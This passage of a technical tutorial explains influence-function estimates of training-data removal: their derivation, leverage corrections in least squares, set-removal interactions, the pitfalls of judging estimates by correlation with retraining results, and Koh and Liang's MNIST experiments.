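# Testing influence estimates against retraining: single points, sets of points and the meaning of a high correlation

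## What an influence estimate predicts and how retraining tests it

An influence estimate predicts how a model would differ if it had been trained without some of its training examples. Measuring the actual difference requires deleting those examples, training again, and comparing the two models. An influence estimate avoids the second training run by using only the existing model and derivatives of its loss.

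Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation*, trace influence estimation to statistical work on outliers in linear regression, in which researchers studied how far one bad data point could shift a fitted line. With ordinary least squares, it can shift the line arbitrarily far. The datasets were tiny by today's standards. Cook and Weisberg, for example, had 24 data points and 10 parameters in 1980. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, applied the technique to modern machine learning, and later researchers scaled it up to language models. People now use it to find mislabelled data, to choose training data, and to decide how much to pay the data's owners.

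Anyone who uses the estimates in these ways assumes that they are roughly right. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) object in *Under the Influence* that this had simply been assumed in evaluations on the pretraining data of large language models. The direct check is to carry out a few of the removals, retrain the model after each one, and compare the results with the predictions.

### The effects of removal

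The loss L(z, θ) measures how badly a model with parameters θ does on example z. Training finds the parameters θ* with the lowest average loss over n training examples. The query is the test example on which we measure the change.

The leave-one-out effect of a training example z is the query loss after retraining without z, minus the query loss of the original model. The set-removal effect is the same difference when a whole set S is removed at once. Both effects can also be defined for quantities other than the loss on a single test example. Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, allow any smooth function of the parameters, such as an average loss over a validation set or the likelihood of a particular answer.

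Here, a positive effect means that removing an example raises the query loss, so the example was helping, and a negative effect means the model does better on the query without it. Hammoudeh and Lowd give the usual names for such examples, proponents and opponents respectively.

### From a small reweighting to full removal

Removal is all or nothing, and calculus needs something gradual. So give z a little extra weight ε in the training objective, and let θ(ε) be the parameters that minimise the result:

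θ(ε) = argmin over θ of R(θ) + ε L(z, θ), where R(θ) = (1/n) Σᵢ L(zᵢ, θ).

At ε = 0 this is ordinary training, so θ(0) = θ*. At ε = −1/n the extra term cancels z's share of the average, which leaves the objective for the other n − 1 examples. The sum is still divided by n rather than n − 1, but a constant factor does not move the minimum. Leave-one-out retraining therefore gives one point on a path that starts at the trained model, and the influence method estimates that point from the path's derivative at ε = 0.

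At a minimum the gradient, the vector of slopes with respect to each parameter, is zero. This holds all along the path:

∇R(θ(ε)) + ε ∇L(z, θ(ε)) = 0.

Now differentiate with respect to ε. Both gradients depend on ε through θ(ε), so the chain rule brings in second derivatives:

[∇²R(θ(ε)) + ε ∇²L(z, θ(ε))] dθ/dε + ∇L(z, θ(ε)) = 0.

At ε = 0 the second term in the bracket vanishes. The rest of the bracket is the Hessian H, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss at θ*, which describes how the loss curves around the trained parameters. Solving for the slope of the path gives

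dθ/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇L(z),

with the gradient taken at θ*. One more use of the chain rule turns a change in parameters into a change in query loss, which moves at the rate −∇L(query)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z) per unit of ε. Full removal is a step of −1/n, so

predicted change in query loss = (1/n) ∇L(query)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z).

A model with a single parameter makes the signs in the influence function estimate easier to follow. Let n = 1,000, H = 2, the gradient of z's loss be 0.5 and the gradient of the query loss be 0.4. Training on z lowers the parameter, because z's loss rises when the parameter rises. Removing z therefore raises the parameter by about 0.5 / (2 × 1,000) = 0.00025, which raises the query loss by about 0.4 × 0.00025 = 0.0001. The predicted change is positive, so z was helping. It is also very small, as single-example effects in large datasets usually are.

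Koh and Liang use the opposite sign. Their influence score is the derivative with respect to *adding* weight to an example, before multiplication by −1/n, so a helpful example gets a negative score.

The inverse Hessian, H⁻¹, distinguishes the formula from a plain measure of similarity between two gradients. Koh and Liang describe it as the resistance of the other training points to the removal of z. Removing z moves the parameters a long way if z pulls them in a direction that barely affects the loss on the rest of the data. When Koh and Liang left H⁻¹ out for a logistic regression that tells handwritten 1s from 7s, every training image with the query's label came out as helpful and every image with the other label as harmful. With H⁻¹ included, many images with the query's label came out as harmful.

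### What the derivation assumes

Koh and Liang assume that the trained parameters minimise the average training loss, and that this loss is twice differentiable and strictly convex. The derivation starts from the fact that the gradient is zero at a minimum, and differentiates that condition. This requires the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, and its inverse. Koh and Liang also take the Hessian to be positive definite, meaning that the loss curves upwards in every direction, so that the inverse exists. Strict convexity also guarantees that there is only one minimum, so retraining has the same correct answer wherever it starts.

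Neural networks usually break these assumptions. Sindlinger and colleagues point out that the networks' loss surfaces are often flat or curve downwards in some directions, and that people rarely train the networks until the loss stops falling. The usual fix is damping, which adds a small constant to the Hessian's diagonal so that the inverse exists. The damped formula no longer follows from the derivation above, which is one reason to test it.

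Even when every assumption holds, the estimate is approximate, because the path θ(ε) is generally curved and the estimate extrapolates along its tangent at the starting point. For one ordinary example among many, the step is short. The predicted effect shrinks like 1/n, and in a well-behaved problem the error from ignoring the curve shrinks like 1/n². An unusual example can still produce a large error, and in least squares a number called leverage gives the exact size of that error.

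Published scores are also often not predictions in units of loss. Sindlinger and colleagues drop the factor 1/n, which doesn't change the order of the examples. Following earlier work, they also scale every gradient to length one after adjusting it for curvature, so that examples with unusually large gradients do not dominate. This divides each example's score by a different number, so it can change the order. Such scores may be useful for search, but their sizes are not directly comparable with a measured change in loss.

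### Sets: the estimates add up, the effects need not

For a set S, give every member the same extra weight ε and repeat the derivation. The single gradient ∇L(z) becomes a sum of gradients, and nothing else changes:

predicted change for S = (1/n) ∇L(query)ᵀ H⁻¹ Σ ∇L(z), summed over the z in S.

The influence estimate for a set of examples is the sum of its members' individual estimates, so after scoring each example once, anyone can score any set by addition.

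If two sets do not overlap, their estimates add up to the estimate of their union. If they do overlap, the sum counts the shared members twice, so one must subtract the shared members' estimate. Suppose examples 1 to 4 have estimates 0.2, 0.1, 0.4 and −0.1. Set A contains examples 1, 2 and 3, for a total of 0.7, and set B contains examples 3 and 4, for a total of 0.3. The two totals add up to 1.0, but the union has an estimate of only 0.6, because the sum counts example 3's estimate of 0.4 twice. This matters in practice when documents fall into overlapping groups, such as groups by author and by topic.

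Heo and colleagues state that additivity follows from the first-order approximation and is not a property of exact retraining. If two documents state the same obscure fact, the model can still learn it when either one is deleted, so both leave-one-out effects may be close to zero. Deleting both removes the fact from the data, so the set-removal effect is large, and the sum of the two single effects would not reveal it. Hammoudeh and Lowd likewise report that related examples can have a joint effect much larger than the sum of their separate effects. A sum can also be too large. Adding a near-duplicate of something already in the data has little effect, so a sum overstates what the two copies contribute together.

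Where does the straight-line argument lose the interaction? One place is the query loss, which the estimate treats as a straight line in the parameters. Heo and colleagues keep its curvature and get an extra term,

(1/2n²) u_Sᵀ H_f u_S, where u_S = Σ H⁻¹ ∇L(z) over the set

and H_f is the Hessian of the query loss. Multiplied out, this is a sum over *pairs* of examples. If k examples all push the parameters the same way, the additive estimate grows like k and the pair term like k², so a correction that is negligible for one example can matter a good deal for a large group of similar ones. When the query loss curves upwards the term is never negative. Removing helpful examples then does more damage than the sum predicts, and removing harmful ones brings less benefit.

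The other source of error is the estimated change in the parameters. Deleting a set of points also changes the Hessian, but the estimate still uses the Hessian from before the deletion, and the pair term doesn't correct for this.

Heo and colleagues tested their correction by retraining from scratch on six combinations of dataset and model, from logistic regression to a small image network. They built groups of similar examples because they expected summed estimates to do badly on them. Ordinary summed estimates ranked the groups well on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, but hardly at all on the harder combinations. Adding the pair term improved the rank correlation in every case, by up to 0.67. Because the groups were chosen to be difficult, the result is weak evidence about random sets, but it shows that the interactions are large enough to measure.

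### The scatter plot

To test influence estimates, a researcher chooses some training examples or sets of examples and writes down the estimate for each. The researcher then removes the first example or set, retrains the model, records how much the query loss changed, and puts the removed examples back before repeating the process with the next. Each removal becomes one dot on a plot, with the predicted change on the horizontal axis and the measured change on the vertical. If the estimates are perfect, all the dots lie on the line of equality, where measured equals predicted.

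Each dot requires a training run, so the number of dots depends on how much compute training takes. When training involves randomness, the dots also scatter vertically because models trained on the same data differ from one another, a variation called retraining noise.

Most papers summarize the plot with a correlation coefficient. The Pearson correlation r is the covariance of the predicted and measured changes divided by the product of their standard deviations. It ranges from −1 to 1 and reaches 1 when the dots lie exactly on a rising straight line. The Spearman correlation replaces each value by its rank and then computes r on the ranks, so it reaches 1 whenever the predicted and measured changes are in the same order, even if the dots don't lie on a straight line.

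Pearson and Spearman correlations are often close. If the pairs follow a joint normal distribution, Spearman equals (6/π) arcsin(r/2), where r is the Pearson correlation, so a Pearson correlation of 0.90 corresponds to a Spearman correlation of 0.89. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse, 2026) compared the two in 220 settings of a test that removes random subsets, and the gap was never much more than 0.02. A wide gap therefore suggests that the plot has a few extreme points or a bend.

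Two other numbers measure what correlation leaves out. The slope of the best-fitting line of measured against predicted change shows whether the predicted changes are the right size. A slope of 3 means that removing points changes the loss three times as much as predicted, apart from any constant shift. The mean absolute error is the average distance between predicted and measured change, in units of the loss.

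### Why r can be high when the predictions are wrong

Suppose an estimate predicts that four removals will change the loss by 1, 2, 3 and 4 thousandths of a unit, respectively. Here are four possible results of retraining.

| Measured changes | Pearson r | Spearman | Slope | Mean absolute error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3, 6, 9, 12 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| −4, −3, −2, −1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
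| 1, 4, 9, 16 | 0.98 | 1 | 5 | 5 |

Pearson's r ignores scale, so it is 1 in the second row although every effect is three times the prediction. It also ignores offset. In the third row, the estimate has the wrong *sign* for every effect. It predicts that all four examples are helpful, but the model does better without each of them. Both correlations and the slope are still 1, and only the absolute error reveals the problem.

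Offsets like this occur in practice. Koh and Liang show that when training stops a little short of the minimum, the estimated parameter change differs from the result of a corrective step towards the new minimum by roughly the same constant for every training example. A correlation across training examples does not reveal such a constant.

Bland and Altman (1986), in *Statistical methods for assessing agreement between two methods of clinical measurement*, criticized researchers for using the correlation coefficient r to decide whether a new instrument could replace an old one. Two sets of measurements can correlate perfectly and still disagree, because r does not change with scale. Their example is a skinfold caliper, which measures a double thickness of fat. The correlation between its readings and half its readings is exactly 1, but the two sets of numbers can't be used interchangeably.

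They made another complaint, which matters even more for retraining tests: r rises with the spread of the values. Say that

measured change = predicted change + error,

where the error has a standard deviation of 1 and is unrelated to the prediction. If the predictions have standard deviation s, then r = s / √(s² + 1). With s = 0.5 that comes to 0.45, a mediocre result.

If we add an equal number of removals with predicted effects of +10 or −10, half each, and the same errors as before, the standard deviation of all the predictions rises to about 7.1 and r rises to 0.99. The predictions are no more accurate than before. With normally distributed errors, the mean absolute error stays at 0.8, and r among the original removals is still 0.45. Spearman correlation, which uses only ranks, rises slightly less. If the original predictions are also normally distributed, it goes from 0.43 to about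 0.91, because nearly all of the ordering now comes from the differences between the large negative, small and large positive effects.

The tester controls this spread by choosing which examples to remove. Testing only the examples with the largest estimates, positive or negative, widens it, as does mixing small sets with large ones. An r of 0.99 from such a collection is good evidence that the estimates distinguish large effects from small ones and get their direction right, but not that they rank the small effects correctly. A low r over a narrow range is just as ambiguous, since the same errors might still give a high r if the test included a few large effects.

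Bland and Altman's own data show the pattern on a smaller scale. They measured how fast 17 people could breathe out, using two kinds of meter, and found r = 0.94. For people below 500 litres per minute r was 0.88, and for people above it 0.90. Both correlations were lower than for the whole group, although the measurements were the same. Despite the overall correlation of 0.94, for most people one meter could be expected to read anywhere from about 80 litres per minute below the other to 76 above, which Bland and Altman judged unacceptable for clinical use. They recommended plotting the difference between the two measurements against their average. In a retraining test, that plot would make an offset or a wrong scale easy to see.

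Finally, r is uncertain when there are few pairs, and there are often few because retraining takes a lot of compute. Fisher's approximation gives a quick estimate of that uncertainty. The transformed value z = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)) has a roughly normal distribution with standard error 1/√(N − 3) for N pairs. Taking 1.96 standard errors on either side of z and transforming back gives a 95% interval for the correlation. SAS's *The CORR Procedure* uses the same method with a small bias correction, which this calculation omits. For 20 removals and an observed r of 0.80, z is 1.10 and the margin is 1.96/√17 = 0.48, so the interval runs from 0.55 to 0.92.

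Fisher's interval for an observed correlation of 0.45 from 20 removals runs from 0.01 to 0.74, so it barely rules out a correlation of zero. With 500 removals, the interval for an r of 0.80 would run only from 0.77 to 0.83. The approximation assumes independent pairs from a joint normal distribution. Influence values often include a few extreme examples that largely determine r, and the real uncertainty can then be larger than the interval suggests.

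## Two models with exact answers: the sample mean and least squares

When a neural network's measured changes differ from the estimates, the cause could be retraining noise, training that stopped early, an approximate inverse Hessian, or the straight-line extrapolation. For the sample mean and least squares, only the extrapolation can cause a difference, because both have a quadratic loss with a single minimum and a formula gives the retrained model exactly. The effects in this section are changes in a parameter or a prediction instead of a loss. These are linear in the parameters, so the query's curvature adds no error.

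### The sample mean

The mean x̄ of n numbers is the value of θ that minimises the average of ½(xᵢ − θ)². Giving one number xⱼ an extra weight ε moves the minimum to

θ(ε) = (x̄ + ε xⱼ) / (1 + ε), so θ(ε) − x̄ = ε (xⱼ − x̄) / (1 + ε).

The 1 + ε in the denominator makes the path curve. The influence estimate follows the tangent at ε = 0, so at ε = −1/n it predicts a change of (x̄ − xⱼ)/n, whereas the true change is (x̄ − xⱼ)/(n − 1).

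For a set S of k numbers with mean x̄_S, the summed estimate is k(x̄ − x̄_S)/n and the exact change is k(x̄ − x̄_S)/(n − k). Therefore

exact change = n/(n − k) × summed estimate.

The estimate divides by n, the original number of points, when it should divide by n − k, the number left after removing k points. The actual change in the mean is therefore n/(n − k) times the estimate. With n = 100, this factor is 1.01 for k = 1, 1.33 for k = 25 and 2 for k = 50. For a given n, it depends only on how many points are removed, not on their values.

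If we repeat the retraining test on many different sets of 50 points, each prediction is half the actual change. Plotting actual against predicted changes therefore gives a line through the origin with slope 2, and Pearson's and Spearman's correlations are both 1.

Mixing set sizes lowers r. Sets of 10 lie on a line with slope 1.11 and sets of 50 on a line with slope 2, so no single line passes through all the dots. For random sets, the standard deviation of the summed estimate is proportional to √(k(n − k)), which is 30 for sets of 10 and 50 for sets of 50. The measured changes have standard deviations of 33.3 and 100 in the same units. With equally many sets of each size and a large number of sets,

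r = (30 × 33.3 + 50 × 100) / √((30² + 50²)(33.3² + 100²)) = 0.976.

The best-fitting slope is 1.76, which is wrong for both sizes. The predictions can also rank sets in the wrong order. A set of 50 with a predicted change of 3 has a true change of 6, while a set of 10 with a predicted change of 4 has a true change of 4.4. The correlation is still high, at 0.976, because the larger sets account for most of the spread and all lie on one line. Mixing sets of 10 with sets of 90, where the factors are 1.11 and 10, lowers the correlation to 0.78.

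### Least squares and leverage

Least squares fits a prediction xᵀθ to a target y, where x is a vector of p features and θ holds one parameter for each. Let A = Σ xᵢxᵢᵀ, summed over the training points, and let eᵢ = yᵢ − xᵢᵀθ* be the residual, the error that the fitted model makes on point i. The gradient of ½(yᵢ − xᵢᵀθ)² at θ* is −xᵢeᵢ, and the Hessian of the average loss is A/n. Putting these into the influence formula gives

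estimated change in the parameters = −A⁻¹xᵢeᵢ.

The exact change takes only a few more lines. Call it δ, and let u be the error of the *retrained* model on the deleted point, so u = eᵢ − xᵢᵀδ. At the new minimum the gradient over the remaining points is zero:

Σ xⱼ(eⱼ − xⱼᵀδ) = 0, summed over j ≠ i.

Adding the missing term for point i to both sides makes the right-hand side xᵢu. The left-hand side is now a sum over all the points. Because Σ xⱼeⱼ = 0 at the original minimum, that sum is just −Aδ. So

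δ = −A⁻¹xᵢu.

This is the influence estimate with u in place of eᵢ. To find u, substitute δ back into its definition, which gives u = eᵢ + hu, where h = xᵢᵀA⁻¹xᵢ. Hence u = eᵢ/(1 − h), and

exact change = −A⁻¹xᵢeᵢ / (1 − h) = estimate / (1 − h).

The number h is the leverage of point i. If yᵢ rises by 1, the fitted value at that point rises by h. Leverage lies between 0 and 1 and depends on the features but not on the targets. It sums to p over the dataset, so its average is p/n. The sample mean is the special case with a single feature that always equals 1. In that case, h = 1/n, and 1/(1 − h) is the factor n/(n − 1) from earlier.

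Hinkley (1977), in *Jackknifing in Unbalanced Situations*, points out that eᵢ/(1 − h) is the difference between yᵢ and its prediction from all the other observations. A point with high leverage pulls the fit towards itself, so its residual eᵢ understates this difference. The influence estimate uses eᵢ, so it is too small by a fraction h of the true effect.

The same factor applies to the prediction at any query, because the estimate and the exact change are both multiplied by the same query features. On a scatter plot, each training point therefore lies on its own line through the origin with slope 1/(1 − hᵢ). If all the leverages are equal, as in some balanced experiments, these lines coincide and r = 1. In most datasets the leverages vary, so r is generally below 1 even though the model is linear, the loss is convex and the arithmetic is exact. This is the basic reason not to expect first-order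 estimates to agree perfectly with retraining.

### A regression with ten points

Hinkley reprints a small artificial dataset in which most x values are bunched at the upper end. The model is a straight line with an intercept, and the fitted slope is 1.047. The last two columns of the table apply the formulas above to the slope.

| x | y | Residual | Leverage | Estimated change in slope | Exact change in slope |
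| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.91 | −0.99 | 0.51 | −0.0758 | −0.1542 |
| 3 | 4.24 | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.0117 | 0.0158 |
| 5 | 6.59 | 0.50 | 0.13 | 0.0096 | 0.0110 |
| 6 | 8.22 | 1.08 | 0.10 | 0.0054 | 0.0060 |
| 6 | 7.53 | 0.39 | 0.10 | 0.0020 | 0.0022 |
| 7 | 7.89 | −0.29 | 0.11 | 0.0027 | 0.0030 |
| 8 | 10.13 | 0.90 | 0.14 | −0.0212 | −0.0246 |
| 8.5 | 9.25 | −0.50 | 0.17 | 0.0155 | 0.0186 |
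| 9 | 8.92 | −1.36 | 0.20 | 0.0514 | 0.0642 |
| 10 | 11.35 | 0.03 | 0.29 | −0.0013 | −0.0019 |

The Pearson correlation between the last two columns is 0.981, and the Spearman correlation is 1 because both columns rank the points in the same order. The line of best fit has a slope of 1.73. The largest error is at x = 1, where the estimate is −0.076 and the true change is −0.154. This error of 0.078 makes up about three quarters of the total absolute error over all ten points.

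Without the dot for x = 1, r is 0.999 and the slope is 1.23. So the slope of 1.73 with all ten dots describes neither the nine ordinary points, whose estimates are mostly 10 to 25 per cent too small, nor the unusual one, whose estimate is half the true value.

The point at x = 9 has the largest residual, but removing it changes the slope less than half as much as removing the point at x = 1. According to Hammoudeh and Lowd, several outlier tests from the 1960s and 1970s singled out the point with the largest absolute residual, so here they would have picked x = 9.

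### Removing several points at once

The derivation for one point carries over to a set S. There is now an error uᵢ for each deleted point, and each depends on all the others. Let X_S hold the features of the deleted points, one row for each, and let e_S hold their residuals. Then

exact change = −A⁻¹X_Sᵀ (I − H_SS)⁻¹ e_S, where H_SS = X_S A⁻¹X_Sᵀ.

H_SS is a block of the hat matrix, which turns targets into fitted values. It is not a Hessian, despite the letter H. Its diagonal holds the leverages of the deleted points. The off-diagonal entry hᵢⱼ = xᵢᵀA⁻¹xⱼ is how much the fitted value at point i rises when yⱼ rises by 1.

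Setting the whole of H_SS to zero leaves the summed influence estimate. Keeping only its diagonal gives the sum of the exact leave-one-out effects. The set-removal effect needs the off-diagonal entries as well, and these are the cross terms. For two points,

u₁ = e₁ + h₁₁u₁ + h₁₂u₂,

so the error on point 1 after retraining depends on whether point 2 has gone too. If the points are similar and both lie on the same side of the line, h₁₂ is positive and each deletion makes the other one matter more.

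A least-squares line through the origin, fitted to two copies of (2, 5) and two copies of (1, 5), has slope Σxy/Σx² = 30/10 = 3, so its prediction at x = 5 is 15. Each copy of (2, 5) has leverage 4/10 = 0.4 and a residual of −1. The influence estimate for removing one of these copies is a rise of 1 in that prediction.

Deleting one copy gives a slope of 20/6 and a prediction of 16.67, a rise of 1.67. The other copy has the same leave-one-out effect, so the two effects add up to 3.33. But deleting both copies leaves only the points at (1, 5), so the slope becomes 5 and the prediction becomes 25, a rise of 10.

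| Deleted pair | Sum of estimates | Sum of leave-one-out effects | Set-removal effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both copies of (2, 5), prediction at x = 5 | 2 | 3.33 | 10 |
| Both copies of (1, 5), prediction at x = 5 | −2 | −2.22 | −2.5 |
| x = 1 and x = 9 in the ten-point data, slope | −0.024 | −0.090 | −0.075 |

Leave-one-out retraining would never show the 10, however precise the measurement, because the remaining copy holds the line in place. Correcting each estimate for leverage raises the sum only from 2 to 3.33, still far short of 10. The copies of (1, 5) have a summed estimate of the same size, but each has a leverage of only 0.1, so all three numbers are close together.

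In the last row, the cross terms act in the other direction, so the sum of the two leave-one-out effects overstates the joint effect. The points at x = 1 and x = 9 are at opposite ends of the data, which makes h₁₂ negative, and both residuals are also negative. The summed estimate, however, is far too small, because the two estimates have opposite signs and mostly cancel, and the one for x = 1 is only half as large as it should be.

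For k identical points, the exact effect is the summed estimate multiplied by 1/(1 − kh). This factor is 5 for the two copies of (2, 5). In *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019) derive the corresponding factor for a class of classifiers, using a Newton step in place of the exact solution. They observe that the factor is large when few points remain in the direction of the deleted ones. It is large in the example because the two copies contribute 8 of the 10 units of Σx².

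Cross terms can also matter when each one is tiny. Removing 50 of 100 numbers from a mean gives an H_SS whose entries are all 0.01. Correcting for leverage multiplies the estimates by 1.01, but the true factor is 2. Almost all of the difference comes from the 2,450 off-diagonal entries.

This limits the method proposed in *Rescaled Influence Functions* (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2025), which multiplies each point's estimate by 1/(1 − h) before adding. The rescaling takes little extra computation and keeps the estimates additive. In least squares, the method gives the sum of the exact leave-one-out effects, so it would predict 3.33 for the two copies of (2, 5). Its accuracy guarantee assumes that different training points overlap very little, and duplicates break that assumption. When Rubinstein and Hopkins removed between 0.1 and 5 per cent of the data from logistic regressions, the rescaled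 estimates were much closer to the retraining results than the ordinary ones were.

### Jackknives and regression diagnostics

The derivative and the exact formula come from two lines of work in the 1970s with different aims. The derivative comes from the jackknife, which estimates the uncertainty of a statistic by recomputing it with each observation left out in turn. In *The Infinitesimal Jackknife*, an internal Bell Laboratories memorandum, Jaeckel (1972) noted that leaving out an observation is the same as giving it zero weight. He instead lowered the weight slightly and took the limit, which gives the derivative in ε from the previous section. For the slope of a regression line, he obtained the point's centred and scaled position times its residual, with no leverage factor.

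Jaeckel wanted to estimate variances, not predict the effect of a deletion. He considered the two jackknives nearly the same for large n and thought the choice would probably depend on which was easier to compute. For regression, he added the condition that no small subset of the points should contribute too large a share of the spread in x. In later terms, this rules out points with very high leverage.

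Cook (1977), in *Detection of Influential Observation in Linear Regression*, asked how far the fitted parameters would move if each point were deleted in turn. Answering this seemed to require n + 1 regressions, but a known formula for updating the inverse of A, which contains the factor 1/(1 − h), reduced this to one. Cook combined leverage and residual into a single number, now called Cook's distance. By this measure, a point with leverage 0.9 and a residual of 1 standard error matters about as much as a point with leverage 0.25 and a residual of 5.2 standard errors. In employment data for 1947 to 1962, 1956 had the largest residual in standard errors, but removing 1951 would have moved the fit most.

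Hinkley connected the two lines of work later that year by writing the influence function as n(1 − h) times the exact change. He regarded the leverage factor as a nuisance. With the x values of the ten-point example, the true variance of the slope is 0.014. The ordinary jackknife, which uses the exact deletions, gives 0.021 on average, and Hinkley's weighted version, which uses the influence function, gives 0.012. The influence function was designed to measure uncertainty, and in this example it does so better than the exact deletions, although it is worse at predicting the effect of a deletion.

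*Logistic Regression Diagnostics* (Pregibon, 1981) extended the diagnostics to logistic regression, using quantities that the fitting procedure already produces. Logistic regression has no closed formula for the refitted model, so approximations such as the Newton step replace the exact deletion formula. Koh and Liang returned to the derivative in 2017, when they used influence functions in machine learning.

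### Which errors shrink with more data

In least squares, the estimate understates the effect of leaving out a point by a fraction h, the point's leverage. The average h is p/n for a model with p parameters and n points. With 10 parameters, that average is 1 per cent for 1,000 points and 0.01 per cent for 100,000 points.

Rare points can have high leverage even when the average leverage is low. In a least-squares model that fits a separate mean to each of many categories, a point in a category with m members has leverage 1/m, however many points the other categories contain. In a category of four, the true leave-one-out effect is therefore always 1.33 times the estimate. More data improves the estimates for all points only if it also lowers the largest leverages.

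The error also doesn't shrink if the number of parameters grows along with the data. With half as many parameters as points, the average leverage is 0.5. If the features are random, all the leverages will be close to that value, so the estimates will be about half the true effects but still correlate with them almost perfectly. Rubinstein and Hopkins suggest that this explains why influence estimates order sets of points well but consistently understate their effects, a pattern that had puzzled earlier researchers. When they used fewer and fewer examples from a dataset of film reviews while keeping the 512 features, the ordinary estimates became steadily less accurate and the rescaled ones held up much better.

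For sets, it matters whether k grows with n. Removing 25 numbers from a sample of 100 gives a factor of 1.33, while removing 25 from a sample of 10,000 gives 1.0025. Removing a quarter of the sample gives 1.33 at any sample size. Removing a random quarter of a large least-squares dataset gives about the same factor, provided that there are many more points than parameters and no point has very high leverage, because A shrinks to about three quarters of the original.

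Sets of similar points may not follow this pattern, because a small share of the dataset can supply most of the information about one direction. If we add a million points at x = 0 to the four-point example, the fit doesn't change, because every line through the origin has the same height at x = 0. The two copies of (2, 5) are now only about two millionths of the data, but the estimates for removing them still add up to 2, and removing both still changes the prediction by 10.

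## Single training points: the 2017 tests on MNIST

Most classifiers have no formula for the retrained model, so measuring the true leave-one-out effects requires retraining. Koh and Liang did this for three models trained on the handwritten digits in MNIST, and later researchers copied much of their procedure. For each model, they picked a test image it had misclassified and estimated how much each training image affected the loss on that test image. They then took the training images with the largest estimates, positive or negative, and retrained the model, leaving out one of these images at a time.

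| Model | Training data | Images tested | Retraining | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Logistic regression | Ten digits, 55,000 images | 500 | To the only minimum | Close match |
| Linear support vector machine, raw loss | 1s and 7s | 100 | To the only minimum | Effects greatly overestimated |
| The same machine, smoothed loss in the estimate | 1s and 7s | 100 | To the only minimum | r = 0.95 or 0.91, depending on the smoothing |
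| Convolutional network | Ten digits, 10% of the images | 100 | 30,000 more steps from the trained parameters | r = 0.86 |

### Logistic regression

The logistic regression had 7,840 parameters, one for each combination of the 784 pixels and ten digits. A penalty on large parameters made the loss strictly convex, so the model met the assumptions behind the influence formula. The penalty also limited how much any one of the 55,000 training images could change the fit, which kept errors from leverage small.

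The estimate requires H⁻¹v, where v is the gradient of the query loss. Inverting a matrix with 61 million entries is slow, so Koh and Liang used conjugate gradients, which searches for the vector t that minimises ½tᵀHt − vᵀt. That vector is H⁻¹v, and the search only requires multiplying H by vectors. One search is enough for the whole training set, because each image's estimate is then a single dot product with H⁻¹v. The predicted and measured changes matched closely.

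They also tried a cheaper approximation, based on the series

H⁻¹v = v + (I − H)v + (I − H)²v + …

which converges if the loss is first scaled so that no curvature exceeds 1. If H is the single number 0.5, for example, the series is 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + …, which adds up to 2. At each step, the approximation replaces H with the Hessian of one randomly drawn training image. Koh and Liang averaged ten runs of 5,000 steps, so they drew fewer images than the dataset contains, and the estimates were still accurate. A single run gave noisier results but still picked out the most influential images. For this model, then, neither the straight-line extrapolation nor a rough inverse Hessian did much damage, at least among the 500 images tested.

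### The support vector machine and its missing curvature

A linear support vector machine also separates two classes with a weighted sum of pixels, but it uses the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − s), where s is the margin. The margin is the model's score multiplied by the correct label, +1 or −1. The loss is zero for margins above 1 and rises in a straight line as the margin falls below 1, so it has a corner at s = 1 and no curvature anywhere else.

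Koh and Liang set the derivatives at the corner to zero and applied the influence formula as usual, but the estimates were far too large. They attribute this to the second derivative containing no information about how close a training point is to the corner.

A machine with a single weight w shows how this goes wrong. Suppose it has ten training points and minimises ¼w² plus the average hinge loss. Nine points have margin w and the tenth has margin ½w. The total slope is −0.45 just below w = 1 and +0.45 just above it, so the minimum is at w = 1, where nine points sit on the corner of the hinge loss. Removing the tenth point changes the two slopes to −0.4 and +0.5. The minimum stays at w = 1, so the leave-one-out effect on w is zero.

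The influence formula instead predicts a change of (1/10) × (−0.5)/0.5 = −0.1, because the tenth point's gradient is −0.5 and the only curvature the formula includes is 0.5, from the penalty. If w fell to 0.9, the other nine points would all start to incur a loss. That loss keeps w at 1, but the second derivative at w = 1 doesn't include it.

Koh and Liang's remedy was to keep the trained weights but compute the estimate from a smoothed loss,

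t log(1 + exp((1 − s)/t)),

which approaches the hinge as t shrinks. Its curvature is 1/(4t) at the corner and fades within a few multiples of t on either side. In the one-weight example, the predicted change goes from −0.1 with the raw hinge to −0.018 with t = 0.1 and −0.0002 with t = 0.001. On MNIST, r was 0.95 with t = 0.001 and 0.91 with t = 0.1. Koh and Liang measured the actual changes with the original hinge loss throughout, so the smoothing affected only the prediction. Too large a t makes the estimates worse because it gives curvature to points that are well away from the corner.

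Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Approximate Leave-One-Out for Fast Parameter Tuning in High Dimensions*, derived the formula for the limit as the smoothing goes to zero. For a training point off the hinge's corner, the formula splits the point's features into a combination of the features of the points on the corner and a remainder at right angles to all of them. Only the remainder counts towards the effect of removing the point, whereas the raw hinge estimate counts both parts.

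The overestimate is therefore large for an image whose features mostly repeat those of the images on the corner and small for an image that differs from them, so dividing by a constant factor wouldn't correct it.

Another problem with the MNIST estimates was that no training image with the query's label could come out as harmful. With the penalty that Koh and Liang used, the raw hinge makes H equal to 0.01 times the identity matrix, so H⁻¹ only multiplies everything by 100. Each estimate is then a scaled dot product of two images, and its sign depends only on their labels because pixel values are never negative. Leaving H⁻¹ out of the estimates for the logistic regression on 1s and 7s caused the same mistake.

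### A network that had not converged

The third model was a small convolutional network with 2,616 parameters. Koh and Liang kept it small, and used only a tenth of the training images, because they had to retrain it many times. It had not converged after 500,000 steps, since another 500,000, each using the whole reduced training set, lowered the training loss from 0.14 to 0.12. The Hessian was not positive definite, so they added damping of 0.01. For each of the 100 removals, they continued training from the existing parameters for 30,000 steps.

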